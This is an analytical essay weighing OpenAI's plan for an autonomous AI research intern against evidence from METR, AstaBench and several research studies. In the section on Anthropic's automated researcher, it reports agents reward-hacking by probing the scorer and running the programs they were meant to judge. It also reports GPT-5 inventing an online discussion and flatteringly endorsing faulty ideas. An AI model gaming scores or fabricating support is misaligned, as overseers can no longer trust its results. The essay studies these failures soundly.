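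On LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post, a researcher who had joined OpenAI the week before shared the announcement and hoped that other companies would publish similar data. Commenters discussed the presentation more than whether OpenAI had an intern. One was glad of some of the information but disliked the opening sentence enough to close the page twice. Another asked why two of the charts showed different success rates. They differed because one showed individual months and the other showed an average from January to July.

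### What an outside test would need

No outside organisation appears to have tested OpenAI's claim by early December 2026. Epoch AI, which supplied the list of phases, does not seem to have published an assessment of the intern. A search also found none from the AI news blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, though he writes so much about OpenAI that he may well have discussed it.

METR has done the most closely related work. It investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in one of the summer's incidents, though not how well they do research, and it also tests publicly available models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the skills relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Tests like these can show whether a model has the abilities an intern would need, but not how often OpenAI's staff have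 to step in when it works on the company's own code.

Somebody would need access to the laboratory to find that out. Anthropic gave METR such access in the autumn for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could say when this had happened and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers got an independent judgement but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. A similar assessment of OpenAI would probably have the same problem.

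The assessors would have to define a research intern before they saw any results, including how much help it may have and how often it must succeed. They would also need to choose the tasks themselves, or draw them at random from the work that OpenAI's researchers were about to start. OpenAI's figures cover only jobs that someone had already decided to give to an agent, whereas a random draw would include jobs that researchers keep for themselves because they expect an agent to fail. The assessors could use Epoch AI's six phases to make sure that the tasks did not all come from Build and Run.

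Most of the tasks would have to take a person several days. Human judges should assess the results without knowing whether a person or an agent did the work, and they should record unclear results as unclear instead of dropping them. To save time, the assessors could use an AI classifier after checking how often it agreed with the human judges. They would also need to record every intervention, because a one-line hint is much less help than an hour spent rewriting the agent's plan.

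The test would also need human interns. OpenAI chose to compare its agent to an intern, but its figures don't include how often a student finishes a three-day task without help. An agent that finished such tasks 35% of the time would have a good claim to the title if students managed 30%, but not if they managed 80%.

None of this would be especially expensive for a company of OpenAI's size. Fifty tasks of three days each come to 150 working days, which ten interns could finish in three weeks. With only fifty tasks, a measured success rate of 35% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, which is still small enough to distinguish an intern that usually works alone from one that usually needs help.

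## The technical objection: errors add up over long tasks

Downey, who works at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, told Heaven that the longer a series of tasks, the less likely an agent is to get them all right. An agent could do well on almost every task and still rarely finish a project. He said this in an article about OpenAI's plan, but it applies to any research agent.

Downey's evidence was a set of tests that he and his colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. He warned that the results might be out of date and said he no longer trusted his own predictions. The argument can still hold, because it depends on how reliable agents are rather than on a forecast, and people have kept measuring their reliability.

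### The tests of summer 2025

Heaven's article doesn't name the tests, but Downey was almost certainly talking about *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored. *AstaBench* tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems covering much of what a scientist does at a computer. It supplied standard search tools that left out papers newer than a cut-off date, and recorded what the answers cost. Ordinary software scored some answers, and language models scored the rest against a marking scheme.

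In a simple loop of thinking, acting and looking at the result, GPT-5 scored 44% overall.

| Kind of work | Example | GPT-5's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding the literature | Finding the papers that match a difficult query | 54.6% |
| Writing and running code | Reproducing the analysis in a published paper | 55.0% |
| Data analysis | Finding a hypothesis that a dataset supports | 30.5% |
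| Whole projects | Taking a research question through to code and a written report | 36.1% |

The Allen Institute's own agent, Asta v0, scored higher, at 53%. It classifies each problem and passes it to a more specialised agent.

GPT-5 did well on small, well-defined tasks. It filled in short pieces of data-science code correctly 78% of the time and answered 83% of a set of multiple-choice questions about biology papers. Its score fell to 41% when it had to get experiments running from other researchers' badly documented code, where it is very hard to predict what will break. The score also depended heavily on the software around the model. In another agent framework, GPT-5 scored under 4% on the same experiments. So GPT-5 has no single error rate that can be put into a formula.

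The whole projects come closest to Downey's argument. Each began with a research question about AI or language technology and a detailed description of the steps for investigating it, usually ten to fifteen. The best agents completed about 70% of the steps. Bragg and colleagues calculated that at this rate an agent would get ten steps in a row right only about 3% of the time, and the real results were similar. Of the few agents whose full-completion rates they reported, none finished every required step on more than 5% of the projects in a set, or two out of forty.

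GPT-5 was not one of those few agents, so the clearest evidence of compounding is about other models, all of them now old. A language model also graded the steps, and its grading errors would compound too. If it wrongly failed 2% of correct steps, it would reject about a quarter of perfect fifteen-step projects. Errors at that rate can't explain a completion rate near zero, but they would keep even a flawless agent's measured rate well below 100%.

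### The arithmetic, with and without review

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and that the steps are independent, meaning that how one step goes makes no difference to the odds at the next. The chance of getting $n$ steps right in a row is then

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. Over a hundred steps, that chance falls to about 0.6%.

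This assumes that nobody ever fixes anything. If the agent, another agent or a person finds and repairs a share $r$ of the mistakes before they do any damage, the reliability of each step rises to

$$p' = 1 - (1 - p)(1 - r)$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, four out of five mistakes disappear and $p'$ is 0.99. The chance of getting through twenty steps is now about 82%.

So a fairly ordinary amount of checking turns a project that usually fails into one that usually works. But the chance of success still falls as projects get longer. At 99% per step, it is back down to about 37% after a hundred steps, so the review allows a project about five times as long at the same odds. To have an even chance of completing a thousand-step project, an agent could average no more than about one unrepaired mistake every 1,400 steps.

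### Failures come in clumps

Real failures are much less evenly spread across tasks than the formula implies. METR's page of measurements for new models, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

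An agent can finish more projects if its mistakes are concentrated in some of them. Suppose it makes no mistakes on half of its projects and gets one step in ten wrong on the other half. Its average reliability is 95% per step. Over twenty steps, it would finish all of the easy projects and about 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall, compared with 36% if the same mistakes were spread randomly across all projects.

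On the other hand, clumping makes mistakes harder to repair. METR gives an agent six attempts at each task, and if all six fail, a seventh probably won't help. A second copy of the same model could easily make the same mistake, or approve it when reviewing the first copy's work. An 80% repair rate is therefore optimistic if the reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes the agent makes.

### Which mistakes get repaired

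An agent is most likely to fix a mistake when something visibly goes wrong. If a program crashes or fails a test, the agent can use the error message to change something and easily try again. Much of the routine work in an AI laboratory provides this kind of feedback.

The worst mistakes are early ones that produce plausible results. For example, an agent might accidentally include some test questions in a model's training data. The code would run, the model's score would go up, and every later experiment would build on an improvement that doesn't exist. People are much less likely to look for a bug in a good result than in a bad one, so weeks of work may depend on the result by the time somebody fails to reproduce it.

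*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of attempts to have agents carry out research, reports that agents set up baselines with completely different settings from those planned. Baselines are the existing methods against which researchers compare a new idea. The mistake can stay hidden because the program may still run, but it may make the comparison worthless.

Noticing a problem isn't always enough either. In one of the projects, an agent made a mistake in the code for a baseline. It kept simplifying the project instead of debugging the code, until it had abandoned the main research idea. Agents also lost track of earlier decisions during long tasks, so the researchers made them write down their decisions at the end of each session. This form of review takes little effort and makes some hidden mistakes easier to find later.

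### Pachocki's reply

Pachocki gave Heaven several reasons to expect agents to be able to work alone for longer. Models are becoming more capable in general. Reasoning models can backtrack when an approach fails. Training on hard problems with many parts also gives them practice at the kind of work long projects require.

Greater capability raises $p$ in the formula, and backtracking raises $r$. Training on long problems could raise both. Pachocki was therefore arguing that the numbers people put into the formula would keep improving, not that the arithmetic was wrong.

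Past progress supports Pachocki. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method for measuring the length of the tasks that models can finish. It attributed the growth in that length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This is close to what Pachocki described, and it came from outside OpenAI a year before his interview.

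His reply is less convincing for mistakes the model doesn't notice. A model can learn to backtrack by training on problems whose final answers software can check, because failed attempts earn no reward. It is less clear that this habit helps when a flawed experiment gives an encouraging result, since the model then has no reason to backtrack.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR's measurements are the best available test of both men's views. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has to use an estimate instead. It then fits a curve to an agent's results, which gives the chance of success at each length:

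$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

| When METR published the result | Model | Length of task it finishes about half the time |
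| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from The Information, as cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and is presumably a 50% horizon like the others. According to Faisal, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, much faster than from 2019 to 2025, when it doubled a little less than twice a year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she already considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

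#### Does success fall as fast as the formula predicts?

These data also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. METR estimated that GPT-5 had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take humans 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on LessWrong. If mistakes happened at a constant rate per minute of human work, its success rate would fall to 50% at about 78 minutes, but METR's 50% horizon was 137 minutes. GPT-5's success rate fell with task length, as Downey would expect, but more slowly than simple compounding predicts. This is suggestive at best, because both horizons depend on METR's choice of curve.

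A statistical analysis gives similar evidence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to how hard they were for the models. If errors simply compounded, a 30-minute task would have fifteen times as many chances for a mistake as a 2-minute one and should be much harder. Outside that range, difficulty did rise steadily with length. Fithian concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

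#### How far to trust the figures

The exact lengths are uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When Opus 4.6 came out, the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

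METR then added much longer tasks for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, so an estimated horizon of about a week should be more reliable than it would have been in the spring.

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

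A factor of two wouldn't matter much, since at the recent pace it amounts to three or four months of progress. A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that software can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

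According to OpenAI's internal figures, in October 2026 its agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs without help. METR's 50% time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, the length of task it could complete about half the time, was about forty hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI counted even a small correction as help, and its staff already know the code they work on, so a job that takes them three hours might take METR's contractors much longer. Even so, METR's horizon doesn't show how long a project a laboratory can leave to an agent unsupervised.

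Other employers might find the same. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model in METR's chart. None met the standard that it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### How much of the objection survives

The strongest version of Downey's argument, that compounding mistakes will keep long projects out of reach, looks wrong. If agents couldn't correct their own mistakes, the length of tasks they can complete probably wouldn't have grown from a little over two hours to about a week in fifteen months. Downey was right to caution that the results could be out of date. The Allen Institute's figures fairly reflect what agents could do in mid-2025, but they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

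A more modest version of the objection holds up well. Agents still fail more often on longer tasks, and reliable success is much harder to reach than occasional success. GPT-5's 80% horizon was five to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR has found that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so if the ratio still holds, GPT-6 Astra would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours, or roughly one working day, even on METR's tidy tasks.

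If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 22 working weeks by March 2028, OpenAI's date for the full system. Many research projects take no longer than that. At 80% reliability, the horizon would be about four weeks. Sixteen months is a long time to extrapolate such a steep trend, but on these numbers OpenAI's date isn't absurd, and compounding errors alone are no longer a good reason to dismiss it.

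The evidence still doesn't support the conclusion that agents will soon run a laboratory's research by themselves. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, although it was uncertain.

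OpenAI could also compensate for a modest success rate by running the same project many times. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would almost certainly include a good one. The advantage would be smaller if attempts at the same project tended to fail together, and some projects might fail all ten times. The company would also have to recognise the good attempt. That is easy for a formal proof or a faster program, but if a result depends on a subtle mistake made in the first week, the flawed attempt may look like the best of the ten.

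## The scientific objection: research is more than problems with checkable answers

METR's measurements show agents managing much longer tasks, but mostly tasks whose results software can score, and a lot of research can't be scored that way. According to Heaven's March article, OpenAI thinks a system that can solve coding problems can solve any problem. The main scientific objection to the plan is that coding is a poor stand-in for research, though the people who have tested this were mostly studying AI research in general rather than OpenAI's plan.

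### From coding to any problem

The inference is too strong if taken literally, and Pachocki probably wouldn't defend it that way, given his doubts about letting a model design a whole system. But the plan does depend on a weaker version. Agents must be able to do research at a computer, just as they can write code, and the skills they learn on problems with checkable answers must carry over to problems without them.

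Being limited to a computer is no great obstacle in AI research, because people already do nearly all of it that way. Other sciences are harder. OpenAI conceded in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that "Biology is different", because progress depends on laboratory experiments that take time and money. Even so, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing protein by 40%. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5's changes had made a DNA cloning method 79 times more efficient.

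So agents can work on physical problems if robots or people run the experiments. But in both projects, GPT-5 had a number to improve. The weaker of the two assumptions is that its skills carry over to problems without such a number, and these projects provide little evidence about that.

### Why models improve fastest on checkable problems

A verifiable task is one whose result somebody can check cheaply and clearly, such as a formal proof or code with tests. These tasks suit reinforcement learning, the method that companies use to train reasoning models. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned high scores. In symbols, training adjusts the model's internal settings, $\theta$, to raise its average reward:

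$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)]$$

Here $y$ is one attempt, $\pi_\theta$ is the model that produces it, and $R(y)$ is the reward, which might be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Running the tests takes very little computing power, so a company can score millions of attempts.

It's much harder to define $R$ for a research idea. The true reward might depend on whether other scientists are still building on the idea in two years. A company can't wait that long, so it needs a substitute, such as ratings from experts or from another AI model. Expert ratings are slow and expensive. AI ratings are cheap, but the model being trained may learn to get high ratings instead of doing better research.

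Progress is hard to measure for the same reason. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues called the evidence on open-ended research "thin" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Most tests use narrow tasks with automatic scoring, and most of the others rely on anonymous peer review, which is unreliable even for human work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those accepted.

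Pachocki acknowledged the imbalance in a September 2026 essay, writing that current algorithms generally improve "easy-to-measure capabilities faster than those hard to objectively quantify". He said OpenAI spends a lot of time trying to understand how abilities generalise, but admitted that it has no satisfactory theory of generalisation. He made that admission while discussing alignment, but without such a theory OpenAI also can't predict how far skill at coding will carry over to the rest of research.

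This is a significant concession from the person running the project, but it is only about relative speed. Abilities that are hard to measure could be improving more slowly than others and still fast enough to meet the 2028 goal.

### What open research adds

A researcher has to choose a question, judge whether a result matters, and notice when they have set up the problem badly. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists, contains some good examples.

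One of those scientists, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, needed a certain set of functions to be compact for a proof, and asked GPT-5 whether it was. GPT-5 took 22 seconds to prove that it was, which he thought saved him between one and three hours. The proof looked correct, but Gowers had asked the wrong question. One of his research students, rather than GPT-5, later noticed that the condition he had set was so strict that only multiples of a single function could meet it.

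Gowers found GPT-5 useful for well-defined subproblems and for explaining why some of his ideas couldn't work. When he asked more open-ended questions or offered sketchier ideas, it tended to respond that the ideas worked and to fill in details that proved faulty on close reading.

In another case, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes it answered, wrongly, that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca gave it an easier version of the problem, then repeated the question, and it found them all. He knew the first answer was wrong because he had recently worked out the symmetries himself. Someone working on a new problem would not have had that knowledge and might have dropped a good idea.

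OpenAI's plan avoids part of this difficulty, because people will still choose the overall question. But a large project involves many smaller judgements about which results to believe and what to try next. If staff had to make most of these judgements, the system would need far more than a little human guidance.

### The Erdős episode

Some readers had reason to distrust OpenAI's scientific claims before they heard about the plan. In October 2025, less than two weeks before the livestream, the company's staff wrongly announced a mathematical breakthrough.

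It concerned the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of questions for others to solve. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traced how the claim grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open" on a website that tracks them. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

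Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said "open" meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

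The Decoder especially criticized Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" although he knew what the model had contributed. It said the incident added to an impression that OpenAI was under pressure and careless about its claims. Readers discussed the article on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in a thread copied by frontpage. One accused OpenAI of manipulating results to sustain a financial bubble. Another thought the wording was unclear but not wrong. A third blamed wishful thinking but conceded that "listed as open" was easy to misread.

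Bloomberg's columnist, by contrast, understated what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had simply scraped answers off the internet. Finding them was harder than that, judging by details that Bubeck and colleagues published a month later. One solution followed from a paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem and used different vocabulary. Another was in a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. For a third problem, GPT-5 supplied a small missing step itself.

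The episode is better evidence of how OpenAI checked its announcements than of what GPT-5 could do, but it also illustrates the objection quite well. Experts were wrong about whether the results were new. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, because the proofs existed and the references were real.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-5

OpenAI made a much more careful claim on 20 November 2025. Its *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), which accompanied the case studies, stated that GPT-5 "does not run projects or solve scientific problems autonomously". Scientists chose the questions and methods and checked the results. OpenAI also warned that it had picked the cases to show where GPT-5 had been useful, so they weren't a systematic sample.

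They included four new mathematical results, one of which was a contribution to an Erdős problem. Sellke and another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, were stuck on the last step of a proof until GPT-5 produced the idea that let them finish.

Bubeck and colleagues also included a "cautionary tale" that resembled the October mistake. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a coding theory problem that had interested them for years. It gave several faulty arguments and invented an online discussion to support one of them, but eventually produced an elegant, correct proof. They later learned that a mathematician had published the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without citing the source.

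Three weeks after the livestream, OpenAI described its own model in terms that largely matched the objection. That doesn't contradict the plan, which was about future models. GPT-5 could spend about 20 minutes on a problem, and OpenAI expected deeper results once models could spend hours or days.

### Mathematics and physics in 2026

In mathematics, that expectation turned out to be right. On 8 September 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its research intern, its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the best-known problems in the field. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

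About 10,000 agents worked together on the problem, using an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They had a proof 88 hours after the first agent started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

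This is the closest anyone has publicly come to the system that Pachocki described in March, with thousands of agents sharing ideas on a single large project. The agents produced the proof, but OpenAI's staff supplied much of the judgement about where to look for it. The staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour that other people had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They had separate groups of agents try to prove and disprove the statement. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising and moved agents to it from other problems. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

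#### The dispute over credit

Other mathematicians had supplied some of that judgement too. The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to solve related problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explained that both teams relied heavily on the work of the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. The remaining step was to do this with a smooth force.

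Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from work he and Alpöge did using the company's models. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work before its release. It said anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it couldn't rule this out. The company has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

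Whoever is right, OpenAI's agents had access to a promising published method, and its staff had a hint that the problem might be within reach. Researchers often spend years finding out whether a problem is worth working on and how to begin.

#### Right answers and important ones

Lean can settle whether a proof is correct, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the question mathematicians wanted to answer, and decide how much the answer matters. Scientific American noted that OpenAI had solved the prize problem as written, though many experts imagine it without the outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge soon released a heavily AI-assisted proof without the force, on 20 November, as Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

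Some mathematicians wanted more than correct proofs. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verifying and attributing results and passing on understanding. Buckmaster's experience gives some idea of what they meant. He called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two had planned to spend time on a more elegant version before the news leaked.

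#### Two more results

OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. The models found it on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished physics research calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers realised that the mistakes were in the human solutions. This is modest evidence that a model can expose errors in the solutions used to grade it, at least when the problem is well defined.

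These results refute the version of the objection that treats AI as good only for routine problems. In November 2025, Gowers thought that language models were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem, a view that now looks out of date. But Lean could check the proofs, and the physicists could compare the calculations with worked solutions. OpenAI's most impressive scientific results are all in the kind of work where Pachocki says current methods improve models fastest, so these results can't show how well those methods work elsewhere.

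### Two attempts at open-ended AI research

The most direct test of the objection comes from Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent, which couldn't look up the answer. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The group calls this a shadow evaluation.

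The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. They could rent processors, search the web, start subagents and ask AI reviewers for criticism. One question was about language models' personalities and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model has changed too much for the model to handle.

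| | Personalities | Changed data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the model, out of $3,000 | $1,130 | $1,235 |
| Verdicts from the agent's own reviewer | 4 rejections | 10 rejections |
| Original author's score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey by Kirgis and colleagues beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors were impressed by the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas.

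The problems began when those hypotheses failed. The agents rejected good ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personalities had planned to explore for at least 36 hours but stopped after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time defending the conclusion that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

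The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but mixed the serious ones in with minor complaints. The agents therefore had a fair amount of warning that their work was poor, but failed to use it effectively. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, and never started over.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It found a more realistic dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. This result is compatible with Noam Brown's preference for GPT-5.6 over a human intern, because most of an intern's tasks look more like the engineering that these agents did well.

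#### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches, though the scores were so low that bias probably didn't change the verdicts. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had failed, which may have pushed them towards grand negative conclusions. The core team also disclosed that some of its members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Two of them, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, later wrote with Rishi Bommasani of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

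The results are also from July. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. Because models are changing this quickly, the experiment is weak evidence about what agents can do in December 2026, and even weaker evidence about 2028.

The experiment is better evidence about where the difficulty lies. People gave the agents a good question, so it didn't test whether the agents could choose one. The agents failed at judging evidence and changing course, and the 2028 system would have to do both many times in a project without asking for help.

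The failures may matter less if OpenAI can make most of its progress by improving things it can measure, such as the cost of training a model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they tested might not be essential for automating AI development.

### An automated researcher with a score to improve

Anthropic has shown how well agents can do at AI research when their results can be clearly scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only the judgement of a weaker one. Researchers study this because people may someday have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

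The weak model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

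Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days would have worked about 112, and the researchers were not looking for new methods. Even so, the difference is large for a real research problem, and several of the agents' ideas worked in directions where the researchers had expected failure.

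People still made some of the important choices. The agents did much better when the team gave each one a different research direction to start from. Without these directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

The agents also cheated in several ways, pursuing the substitute reward instead of the real goal, although the experiment's designers had worked hard to prevent this. The agents had no access to the correct test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score. An agent could therefore change one answer, resubmit, and learn from the score which answer was right. In the coding tests, some agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the answers without any help from the weak model.

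The agents' best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and coding problems, while another that the researchers tried worked only on the mathematics. When the team tested one of the top ideas with a much larger model and Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspected that they hadn't applied the idea well. They had tried only one simple way of getting judgements from the model. But a researcher with a score of 0.97 could easily have thought that the problem was almost solved.

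Wen and colleagues offer the best reply to the objection. Critics often say that models lack research taste, a feel for which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues doubt that taste is always necessary, because agents can try many directions and keep whatever works. People could still understand their agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them.

The argument is convincing for problems with a trustworthy score. For other problems, someone has to create the score first, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. OpenAI could make a lot of progress by turning open questions into measurable ones, but its staff would need to be good at predicting how agents might exploit the measurements. None of the Anthropic researchers foresaw the tricks their own agents used.

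## Whether automated research would speed up AI progress

An automated AI researcher could help design its own replacement. If the replacement were better at AI research, it could help build something better still, and this possibility made OpenAI's plan more significant than a product announcement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion".

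OpenAI is deliberately pursuing at least the start of this loop. Noam Brown said in September 2026 that models' ability to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell, according to a post on X that accompanies Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

People often run together three claims about it:

- Agents do a growing share of the work of AI research.
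- AI therefore improves faster than it used to.
- Each increase in speed leads to another, so progress keeps accelerating.

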